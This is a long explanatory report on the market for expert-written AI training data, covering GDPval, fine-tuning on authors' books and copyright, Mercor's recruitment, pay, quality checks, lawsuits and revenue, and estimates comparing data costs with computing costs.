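GDPval gives some evidence of how well models do journalists' work. OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, including reporters and editors, and collected 30 tasks for each. The professionals who wrote the tasks averaged 14 years of experience. Each task comes with the files a worker would need, and the result might be a document, a spreadsheet or a video. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which.

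In September 2025, judges rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. The best newer model OpenAI has since tested reached about 74 per cent. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude matched or outdid the human professionals on editors' tasks. That finding rests on only 45 comparisons per model, because the published results use five tasks per occupation and nine comparisons per task. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that every model did relatively badly when the result was plain text, which is what most reporters file.

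The tasks also suit models because each one supplies all the information needed. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers also excluded any task that required people to communicate with one another, so no model had to conduct an interview.

GDPval's experts produced material that could be used for training as well. They wrote detailed rubrics for their occupations, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). OpenAI also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see if it could do better on GDPval, and it did.

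### Learning to write from published books

The strongest evidence about writing quality comes from fiction and literary non-fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. They paid the writers $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words. They gave three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the same assignment, 20 sample passages, and notes on style and content as the writers.

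The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each of 30 living authors' complete works. They bought the ebooks and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o wrote a description of what happened in each passage, and the model learned to produce the passage from the description. This supervised fine-tuning used existing writing, so nobody had to write new examples.

The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees compared unlabelled pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, and chose the better one. The writers never judged their own excerpts. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which can make a preference look stronger than it is. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, its odds are p ÷ (1 − p) and the human excerpt's are the reverse, so the odds ratio is the square of p ÷ (1 − p). An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that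 readers chose the AI excerpt 74 per cent of the time. The table gives all the results as percentages, with those for prompted models calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Share of choices that went to the AI excerpt | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted models, quality of writing | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned models, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
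| Fine-tuned models, quality of writing | 58% | 70% |

Fine-tuning changed the trained writers' minds, though only modestly on quality, where the 95 per cent interval runs from about 52 to 63 per cent. It also removed features that marked the text as AI-written, such as a high density of clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, identified 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. The imitations were no better for authors with more published work.

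Gunjal and colleagues found that imitating expert answers was the least effective way to train a model on medical questions. In this study imitation worked very well, probably because a style is easier to demonstrate than to describe in a list of criteria. But each fine-tuned model produced only one excerpt, so the result depends on 30 short passages. Every model also received a detailed account of what should happen in the scene. The equivalent job in a newsroom is rewriting, in which someone else has already gathered the facts.

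The general readers' preferences are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the readers hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, their agreement about writing quality was 0.08 for the prompted models and 0.12 for the fine-tuned ones. The trained writers reached 0.41 and 0.67. A developer that wants consistent judgments of prose therefore has a reason to pay trained writers for them, even if its customers are mostly general readers.

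### Copyright

At $75 for 450 words, commissioning ten books of 65,000 words each would cost about $108,000, far more than the researchers in that study paid for ebooks. But using published books exposes a developer to copyright claims, as Anthropic's settlement over pirated downloads showed.

Buying the books legally may not remove that risk. US law allows some copying without permission as fair use, and courts consider, among other things, the copying's effect on the market for the original work. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by 13 authors, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta but accepted that AI could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books. The US Copyright Office calls this "market dilution". Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia Law School, argue that fine-tuning a model on one author's books to imitate that author should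 not count as fair use. They think general training on many authors has a stronger claim. No court has adopted their distinction.

A developer that commissions new writing avoids the copyright argument over that text, even if the finished model competes with other authors, because the contract gives it permission to copy. Copyright protects authors' words, not their style, and there is no infringement without copying. A developer could legally pay writers to imitate a famous novelist, as the researchers did, provided the writers didn't copy the novelist's sentences. The permission covers only the new text, so it doesn't affect claims about the books and articles used in pretraining.

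Ratings and rubrics raise even fewer problems, since they contain little or no writing by other people. A journalist who grades a model's article for accuracy and structure shares professional judgment without handing over a newspaper's archive.

### What commissioned writing cannot supply

Clark said "I don't have to interview anybody" before listing the skills that carried over from reporting to Outlier, including research, fact-checking and a knowledge of politics and history. The work uses what a journalist already knows or can look up, so it adds no new facts about the world.

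Paying for original reporting would not keep a model up to date, because news continues after training ends. Khan said breaking news was one of the main difficulties with Grok. A model has to look up recent articles for current events, and licensing those from news organisations costs developers less than hiring their own reporters. Commissioned work can teach the model how to use the articles, for example by penalising it for stating as fact something only one party to a dispute has claimed.

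Developers also have few ways to tell whether this teaching works. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists need their own benchmark tests for AI tools* argues that AI companies' benchmarks rarely measure what matters in a newsroom, such as accuracy and transparency. Researchers at Northwestern University are trying to develop benchmarks that do.

Some reporting depends on relationships with sources, which no archive contains. The Mill's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news* describes the Manchester newsletter's earlier investigation into the University of Greater Manchester. The reporting led to a fraud investigation, police searches of houses and the suspension of the vice-chancellor. The information came from people who met the reporter in person and decided they could trust her.

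## Mercor: how a supplier recruits, pays and checks experts

Most professionals who produce training data work for a supplier that finds them, pays them and sells what they make, and they never deal with an AI developer. Mercor is one of the largest of these suppliers. It pays the motoring journalist Peter Valdes-Dapena, for example, to critique AI-written articles.

Brendan Foody and two school friends founded Mercor in 2023, when they were 19, to help startups hire software engineers overseas. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article in The Verge, describes how Mercor came to sell data. In early 2024 Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. The engineers complained about missing pay, and Foody decided to cut out Scale AI and deal with AI developers directly.

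### From request to delivery

An order begins when a developer finds a weakness in its model. The Verge's *You Could Be Next*, based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, gives the example of a model that is weak at chemistry. The developer pays a supplier to find chemists, who write tasks until there are enough for a batch. Work stops while the developer sees how the batch affects the model. The developer may then order more, ask for something slightly different, switch to another supplier or drop the project.

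The supplier therefore has to find people quickly. Mercor pays referral bonuses of several hundred dollars, and other recruiters post its jobs on LinkedIn. Applicants upload a résumé, fill in a form and talk to an AI interviewer for about 20 minutes. According to Mercor's guide for applicants, the interviewer asks job-specific questions, then transcribes and evaluates the answers. Applicants can retake an interview up to three times, but hiring managers see how many times they did. Those who get an offer must pass a background check, which typically takes one or two weeks. Some also do a trial task, or a course in writing rubrics that takes most people three to five hours.

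AI interviews are cheap, so Mercor can afford to interview more people than it needs. Katya, a former freelance journalist who spoke under a pseudonym, told The Verge that she had applied for dozens of jobs and got three. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, November 2026) put the company's network at more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Earlier that year, Mercor said that about 30,000 people worked on its platform each week, which is 0.6 per cent of five million.

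Recruits sign up as independent contractors, promise confidentiality and install Insightful, a program that times their work. The program takes a few screenshots an hour while the timer is running and collects other signs of activity, according to Mercor's conduct rules. Mercor can refuse to pay for time that looks idle. It promises in its pay rules that a person reviews every deduction, but warns in its project FAQ that some hours "may be automatically deducted".

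On Katya's first project, hundreds of people wrote requests for a chatbot, the ideal answer to each, and a rubric for marking other answers. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Developers often want only tasks that their current model fails, which workers call "stumpers". These are hard to write because it is difficult to predict what a model will get wrong. For example, a model that can answer advanced physics questions may still give a traveller a route that changes between train lines that don't connect.

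The most elaborate projects simulate a whole office. Mercor puts together a team of consultants, bankers or lawyers and gives them email accounts, calendars and a chat program. They spend several days producing a hundred or more documents, including slides, meeting notes and forecasts, about an invented business decision, such as whether a mining company should build data centres. A second team uses these documents to write tasks that a model working in the simulated office will fail, along with the rubrics and ideal answers.

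These orders are expensive. People who write rubrics say in *Feeding the machine* that refining one often takes 10 hours or more, and people in the industry say that developers order tens or hundreds of thousands for a training run. At $80 an hour, pay for 10,000 rubrics of 10 hours each would come to $8 million. If pay is two thirds of the price, the developer would owe $12 million, which fits The Verge's description of eight-figure contracts.

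### What experts earn

Advertised pay depends heavily on the profession. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives rates from recruiters across the industry. The other rates below come from Mercor's 2026 advertisements: *Geophysics Expert*, *Policy Administration Expert* and a listing for software engineers.

| Profession | Advertised hourly rate | Advertiser |
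|---|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyer | up to $400 | Recruiters cited by Bloomberg |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | Recruiters cited by Bloomberg |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | Recruiters cited by Bloomberg |
| Geophysicist in mineral exploration | $80–90 | Mercor |
| Insurance policy specialist | up to $75 | Mercor |
| Software engineer with at least four years' experience | up to $42 | Mercor |

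Pay also varies within a profession, as the two rates for software engineers show. Even writers can earn well. The Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* discusses why Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, and one playwright told The Verge they made $10,000 a month from this kind of work.

Income is hard to estimate from an hourly rate because the work is irregular and Mercor limits each person's weekly hours, with no pay for unapproved work beyond the limit. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) repeats a New York Times figure that Mercor pays more than 30,000 contractors upward of $4 million a day. That averages roughly $133 per person a day, or about an hour and a half of work at the geophysicist's rate.

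### Checking the work

Developers often can't tell whether an expert's work is right, because they are paying for knowledge they lack. They depend on the supplier to check the work, and the supplier usually has to pay another expert to check it.

The simplest check is a second review, in which another expert reads the finished task and approves it, corrects it or sends it back. At Mercor, a reviewer or project lead explains what is wrong and the writer resubmits the work. If it is still poor, Mercor may end the assignment, but it pays for the hours worked unless the work was spam or broke the rules. But a reviewer who has already seen the writer's answer can make the same mistake. All of FrontierMath's problems had been reviewed, and a later audit still found errors in 42 per cent of them.

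Blind re-solving is a stricter check: a second expert works out the answer without seeing the first one, and the task passes only if the two agree. Suppose each expert gets 10 per cent of answers wrong and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 tasks, both will be right on 81, one will be wrong on 18, and both will be wrong on one. At most 82 tasks pass, and at most one of those has a wrong answer, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to at most about 1.2 per cent.

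The supplier has to pay for every solution twice, and then decide what to do with the 18 disputed tasks, half of which already had the right answer. The method also works only for questions with a definite answer. Two lawyers who write the same brief separately will produce different briefs, and both may be good. The closest equivalent for a rubric is to have two experts use it to mark the same answers and see whether their marks agree.

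Suppliers can also track the acceptance rate, the share of submitted tasks that pass review. If a task takes $800 of paid time, each accepted task costs $1,600 when half the tasks pass and $1,000 when 80 per cent do. A supplier can raise the rate by hiring better writers or by telling reviewers to be less strict, and the rate alone doesn't show which happened. Mercor's public rules describe feedback and resubmission, but they don't give an acceptance rate or mention blind re-solving. The developer does its own test by training a model on the batch and checking whether the model improves. This can show that a batch is poor without identifying the bad tasks.

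### Experts who use AI

These checks also assume that the experts did the work themselves. If two experts ask the same chatbot for the answer, they may both copy the same mistake, and blind re-solving will not catch it.

Data companies strictly forbid this kind of AI use. Mercor lets contractors use language models to check grammar and lightly adjust phrasing, but not to judge the quality of answers. It can withhold pay or remove people from projects for misusing AI. It also looks for people who share accounts or have someone else do their work. Since July 2026 it has blocked anyone who signs in through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location.

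The rules are hard to enforce, and tight deadlines give people a reason to break them. One retail expert told The Verge that the target time for a task had fallen from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request that a model couldn't answer. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, make it sound more human. Insightful records a computer only while its timer is running, so it is poorly suited to catching this.

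Her tasks may still have been useful, since the developer ordered requests that the model fails to handle, whoever thought of them. AI-written answers and judgments are a bigger problem. The developer could have generated them itself for very little money, and it may treat them as independent evidence of what a professional would do.

The best-known measurement of the problem is from 2023, when Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for professionals who work through suppliers like Mercor. They generally earn more than crowdworkers and have more to lose if they are caught, which should discourage cheating. But models have become much better since 2023, so their text is more tempting to use and harder to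 recognise. Employees of data companies told The Verge that keeping out model-written text was a constant battle.

### Revenue, margin and run rate

Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. This was 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year.

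Gross revenue includes the money that Mercor passes on to its experts, which is about two thirds of the total according to Zhidongxi's summary of the report (2026), on a Chinese technology site. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, rose from about 27 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. If experts' pay were the only direct cost, a customer would pay about $110 for an hour that earns the expert $80 at the 2025 margin, and $119 at the 2026 margin.

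Mercor usually publicises its run rate, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Foody announced in July that the run rate had passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*), so June's revenue was about $167 million. Two thirds of that is $111 million, reasonably close to the $120 million that Mercor would pay contractors in a month at $4 million a day.

Mercor announced a revenue run rate of $500 million in September 2025 but took in about $361 million over the whole of that year, because its earlier months had been much smaller. A run rate can also overstate future revenue when customers cancel projects at short notice, since a very good month may not be repeated.

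In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation of October 2025. Some of the money bought shares from employees, and the company has not disclosed how much was left for the business. The valuation is about 30 times a year's gross profit at June's pace, so investors are counting on much more growth.

### A few buyers

About 91 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models. Its largest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Verge counts only about half a dozen companies that buy this data in bulk, and they all use several suppliers, so any of them can move an order elsewhere.

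*Feeding the machine* cites the Australian supplier Appen as a warning. Five technology companies provided 80 per cent of Appen's revenue, and its market value fell from more than $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million in 2025. Mercor has so far benefited from customers' freedom to change suppliers. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that some of Mercor's growth came from developers that stopped using Scale AI after Meta bought 49 per cent of that company.

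The same freedom makes it risky for suppliers to promise steady work. A senior employee of one large data company told The Verge that customers keep suppliers "in the dark", so suppliers tell their workers little too. When "a purchase falls through", the employee said, a thousand trained people have nothing to do.

Changes to an order can also reduce pay. A supplier bases its price on how long it expects each task to take. If the developer then asks for something harder, the estimate is too low, and the supplier has to accept a smaller profit, pay workers less or make them work faster. Nearly every Mercor worker The Verge interviewed described rising demands, shorter deadlines and falling pay as projects went on. Mercor's margin rose over roughly the same period. Mercor may have been passing the cost of harder tasks on to workers, but higher prices or a different mix of products could also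 explain the increase.

Work can run out because the model has improved. One linguist had written three or four rubrics a week for a year, but by late 2025 he was lucky to find one question a week that the model couldn't answer. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended. Carolina Perez Sands, who corrected a Mercor client's model in Portuguese and creative writing, found that her corrections became unnecessary within about a week.

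### Cancelled projects and unknown clients

Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a few days later a supervisor told everyone it was over. She had planned to rent an apartment with the money. On her next project, a manager would announce new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, described getting a message at 7 p.m. that new tasks were out and trying to work as many hours as she could before bed.

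The largest cancellation that workers have described came in November 2025, when Mercor told people on Musen, a project for Meta, that the project was ending because of "project scope changes". More than 5,000 people had worked on it at its peak, according to two workers in Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Mercor called the information "inaccurate". Ngo (2025) reports in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* that the company soon offered contractors places on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21.

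Lindsay, an illustrator who had worked on Musen, told The Verge that Nova was exactly the same job. A rate of $16 was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in those states, but that people there already on the project could continue. Mercor's current rules fix each person's rate for the length of a project, but this offers little protection if the company can end one project and offer similar work under another name.

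Workers usually know the customer only as "the client" and the project by a codename. If they find out who the customer is, their contracts forbid them to tell even colleagues. Secrecy protects developers, since a list of tasks would show rivals where a model is weak, but it also prevents workers from proving their experience to another employer. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, calls this secrecy a form of "pricing power" for the developers.

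Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that this is contract work that "can extend, pause, or end at any time". She attributed many of the complaints to people expecting a full-time job.

Similar complaints are common at other suppliers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British doctoral student who did 36 hours of paid work for Scale AI's Outlier and 12 hours of unpaid training, which cut his effective pay from $15 to $11.25 an hour. Mercor's rules are better on this point because the company's own training webinars count as paid time when they are part of the contract.

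### Lawsuits and the data breach

By March 2026 workers had brought three class actions against Mercor within six months, arguing that it wrongly classified them as independent contractors. Contractors have no right to overtime pay, paid leave or unemployment benefits. The plaintiffs say that Mercor exercises "extraordinary control" over workers because it trains them for a new kind of work that they can do only on its platform. In one suit, a worker alleges that he accepted a project without knowing that it involved recording himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and that he risked losing access to the platform if he stopped.

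Both sides can cite Mercor's rules. Most projects let workers choose their hours, and they can work on more than one project if the project leads agree, as independent professionals might. But they cannot negotiate their pay once a project has started, and they must use the company's monitoring software. Workers have brought similar cases against Surge AI and Scale AI, and Scale AI is settling.

In March 2026 hackers stole personal information from Mercor through a software interface that thousands of companies used. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July, according to Zhidongxi. One of the resulting lawsuits would cover more than 40,000 people, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

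### From hours to environments

Mercor wants to depend less on AI developers and hourly labour. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a New York startup whose staff had spent two years building copies of hundreds of business applications, including Slack and Salesforce. Models can practise office work in these copies without sending real emails or changing real customer records. Foody said the purchase addressed "the bottleneck to a frontier lab automating everything that people do".

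Environments could be more profitable than expert hours. Mercor pays for each hour it sells, but once it has built a copy of an application, it can use it for many tasks and perhaps sell it to several customers. The company told investors to expect a gross margin of 46 per cent in 2027 and 56 per cent in 2030, as it grew and its mix of business changed. It also forecast that model developers would provide less than a third of revenue by 2030. Mercor made these forecasts while raising money, and they depend on selling far more to companies that don't develop models.

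Mercor already lists the bank Citi and the finance company Ramp as customers. For companies like these, it builds private benchmarks from their own procedures, finds where a model fails, and can then help train an open model to do better. It is also looking for developers in Asia, including China, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

The company will still need experts, because a copy of Salesforce comes without customer records or tasks. Someone who knows the job has to invent believable records, write the tasks and decide how to grade them. Checking also becomes more important, because a mistake in the simulated software can spoil every task that uses it, not just one task as a rubric mistake would.

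## What expert data costs compared with computing power

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, mostly from companies that spend billions on chips and data centres. In some published comparisons, data costs a thousand times as much as computing, while in another it costs about a twentieth as much. Most of the difference comes from what each author counted as data and as computing.

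### The wages for typing out the web

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training sets of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They deliberately aimed low. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute, an ordinary typing speed that leaves no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Thirty words a minute is 1,800 words an hour, or about 2,400 tokens, so

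cost = (tokens ÷ 2,400) × $3.85.

Typing 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for Llama 3, would take 6.25 billion hours and cost about $24 billion. Typing the 33 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V4's larger model would cost about $53 billion.

Kandpal and Raffel compared these sums with the cost of each training run, counting chips, electricity and, for a few models, engineers' salaries. They found that the data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. The ratio is 300 for GPT-4, but 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, well above that range.

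The ratio of typing cost to computing cost depends mainly on how much computing the model needs for each token. The size of the training set hardly affects it, because both costs rise in proportion to the number of tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 6 × 70 billion = 420 billion operations per token. Suppose a chip runs at a quarter of its peak speed and rents for $2 an hour, both within the ranges Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The chip then processes about 2.1 million tokens an hour, which costs $0.94 per million. Typing a million tokens costs $1,604, about 1,700 times as much. For a model ten times larger, the ratio would be about 170.

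More realistic wages would make the estimated cost of the data far higher. Under the formula, the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but producing the 15th edition cost $32 million before printing. At the encyclopedia's actual cost per word, 15 trillion tokens would cost about $9 trillion.

Nobody has paid such a bill. Kandpal and Raffel use the estimate to argue that developers owe something to the people whose writing they copied. They accept that few developers could pay in full. Even at $3.85 an hour, the data would have cost eight of the ten developers they examined more than a tenth of their annual revenue, and three of them more than all of it. They suggest royalties instead, so that payments would depend on what the model earns. They also discuss the objection that a programmer who learns something from a blog post and gets a promotion owes the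 blogger nothing.

The cost of writing a text is also a poor estimate of the price of a copy. By the formula, typing a 100,000-word book costs $214, about twenty times what Anthropic paid for a printed copy.

### Suppliers' revenue and the final training run

Developers buy expert data, so suppliers' revenue is a more direct measure of its cost. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up the estimated 2024 revenue of major data suppliers, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They compared the total with the computing cost of the final training runs for leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

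They also worked through two small cases in which the developers had published both the computing cost and the amount of data. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent about $500,000 on computing for its M1 model and used about 140,000 items for reinforcement learning. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, needed only $360 of computing and 600 items. Zhu and Kang assumed that each item would cost $100 if a person produced it:

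| Model | Items | Data cost at $100 an item | Computing cost | Ratio | Price per item at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | 28 | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | 167 | $0.60 |

Zhu and Kang assume a price of $100 per item, and they point out that the data would still cost more than the computing if the true price were a tenth of that. The last column shows how far the price could fall before this stopped being true. Neither ratio is based on what the developer paid. For new work by a professional, $100 may be too little, since it buys 15 minutes from the best-paid lawyers in PYMNTS' report. It is far too much for a problem taken from an existing collection or written by another model. A developer that gathered most of its 140,000 items in those ways could easily have spent less than $3.57 on each.

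The total of 3.1 is more reliable, but its inputs are uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg report that Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion. Google is a major customer of data suppliers, but none of the six models Zhu and Kang name is from Google, so their comparison includes at least some data spending without the matching spending on computing.

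Their growth figure is harder to believe. They report that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They acknowledge that the 88 is largely due to Mercor, which grew from $1 million to $100 million in annualised revenue, and they don't expect such growth to continue. But Mercor was too small to have raised the industry's total that much. Surge AI had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a Forbes estimate cited in Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on China's data suppliers. Scale AI's $870 million brings the total to about $2.1 billion. If that total had grown 88-fold, the two companies would have had combined revenue of only $24 million in 2023. The 88 is probably an average of the suppliers' separate growth rates, in which a small company that grows a hundredfold counts as much as a large one that doubles.

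### What the final run leaves out

Zhu and Kang say in a footnote that they counted computing only for final training runs. Before a final run, developers also pay for experiments at smaller scales, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated how much of the total goes to final runs at three companies, using stock market filings for the two Chinese ones:

| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
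|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent.

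Zhu and Kang's ratio of 3.1 compares the cost of data with the cost of computing for final training runs. If those runs make up 9.6 per cent of research computing, the ratio of data costs to all research computing is 3.1 × 0.096 ≈ 0.30. With MiniMax's 22.6 per cent, it is 0.70. Data therefore costs less than research computing if other developers divide their spending in a similar way. Comparing data with all research computing is also fairer, because suppliers' revenue includes data that developers bought for experiments and for models they abandoned.

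The M1 example changes even more. At $100 an item, the data would have cost $14 million. That is 28 times the cost of the computing that Zhu and Kang counted, but only a tenth of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research computing in the year to September 2025.

### One billion dollars and several totals

Barber and Denain reached the opposite conclusion from Zhu and Kang. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compared this with the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on research computing in 2026, and concluded that spending on computing would "dwarf" spending on environments, even after allowing for Anthropic's smaller size.

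The $19 billion appears to come from OpenAI's own projections. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, the company expected to spend more than $9 billion on training in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026. This projection is easy to confuse with OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025, which was also about $19 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), citing the Financial Times. The 2025 figure is an audited total that covers more than computing.

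Anthropic's planned $1 billion can now be compared with its own computing costs. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, so $1 billion would have been about a quarter of that. But the plan ran well into 2026, when computing costs rose steeply. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, most of it for research. Half of the planned $1 billion would have been at most 11 per cent of the research spending in those six months.

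The same $1 billion is a larger or smaller share of other totals. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for the year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* (2026). Both amounts include the cost of serving customers.

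| Compared with | Amount | $1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | about $0.5 billion | 200% |
| Anthropic's research computing, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 24% |
| OpenAI's research computing, 2026 (projected) | $19 billion | 5% |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026, annualised | about $40 billion | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's total computing commitment, 2026 | about $50 billion | 2% |

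The best way to judge whether data is a major cost of developing models is to compare a company's spending on data with its spending on research computing over the same period. Even this comparison is imperfect for Anthropic, because the $1 billion was planned spending and covered only environments, not example answers, preference data or other expert work.

### An upper limit from company accounts

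Company accounts provide another check. Epoch AI divides the expenses of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research computing, computing for customers, staff and everything else. None of them reports data purchases separately, but purchases from outside suppliers presumably fall under "everything else", along with marketing, offices and other costs, so the total for that category is the most they could have cost.

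At MiniMax, the category came to $86 million in the first three quarters of 2025, or 61 per cent of research computing. At Z.ai, it was $48 million in the first half of 2025, or 26 per cent. For Anthropic, Epoch AI could not separate staff from the rest, and the two together came to $2.9 billion in 2025, or 71 per cent of research computing. Bought data therefore cost less than research computing at all three companies, and probably much less. (The Anthropic figures are less certain, since they come from press reports about the company's projections.)

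*Feeding the machine* reports that there are no good statistics for the whole industry, but that investors and insiders put developers' data spending at more than $10 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies. OpenAI's expected training costs and Anthropic's research computing costs for that year add up to over $13 billion, before counting any other developer. On these figures, data would again cost less than computing, though not by a huge margin.

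The $10 billion estimate may be too high. Mercor took about $361 million in 2025. Scale AI had expected $2 billion before some of its customers left, and Surge AI had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024. These add up to less than $3.6 billion, so smaller suppliers and developers' own data teams would have to account for the rest. Investors in data companies also have a reason to describe the market as large.

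Estimates for China conflict too. Z Finance puts the country's core budget for advanced training data at just over 1 billion to 2 billion yuan a year, or roughly $140 million to $280 million. But EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies alone. Both estimates can be right only if Z Finance left out most foreign purchases.

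### What a task costs

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. One founder had mostly seen prices in that range and said $20,000 would be "rare but possible". The most expensive tasks involve especially complex software engineering.

Kourabi and Patel report that a training environment that copies a website costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a customer's behalf. At that price, a hundred cost $2 million. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack.

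An expensive environment can still add little to the cost of each task. One copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, and the developer can reuse it for later models. Spread over 300 tasks, a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,000 to each, and a $20,000 website adds $67. Programming environments often support only one task each, but preparing a code repository is relatively cheap.

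Contracts are correspondingly large. A researcher at one of the newer AI developers had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, and a founder said they often reach seven figures a quarter. Exclusive rights raise the price considerably.

At these prices, the 1,700 tasks that improved Kimi K2.7 Code on six benchmarks would cost between $340,000 and $3.4 million. DeepSeek's 24,667 tasks from GitHub would have cost $5 million to $49 million, but an automated process can extract such tasks from public code for very little.

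Developers can add to that supply by breaking working code on purpose. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, a system in which a model introduces subtle errors into functions or undoes past repairs, while simpler programs reverse conditions or delete loops. The system keeps a change only if it makes at least one existing test fail, and it can combine several small bugs into a harder task. Because nobody has to write each task by hand, the price per task can be far below $200.

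### Prices in China

Chinese prices from November 2026 overlap with the American ones. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about the boom in data companies, reports quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $420) for each record of a user's behavior. A complete recording of someone doing a job can cost about 10,000 yuan ($1,400). An order of 10,000 user records would cost 10 million to 30 million yuan. However, the Chinese prices are mostly for records of existing activity, while the American prices are for tasks written to be graded.

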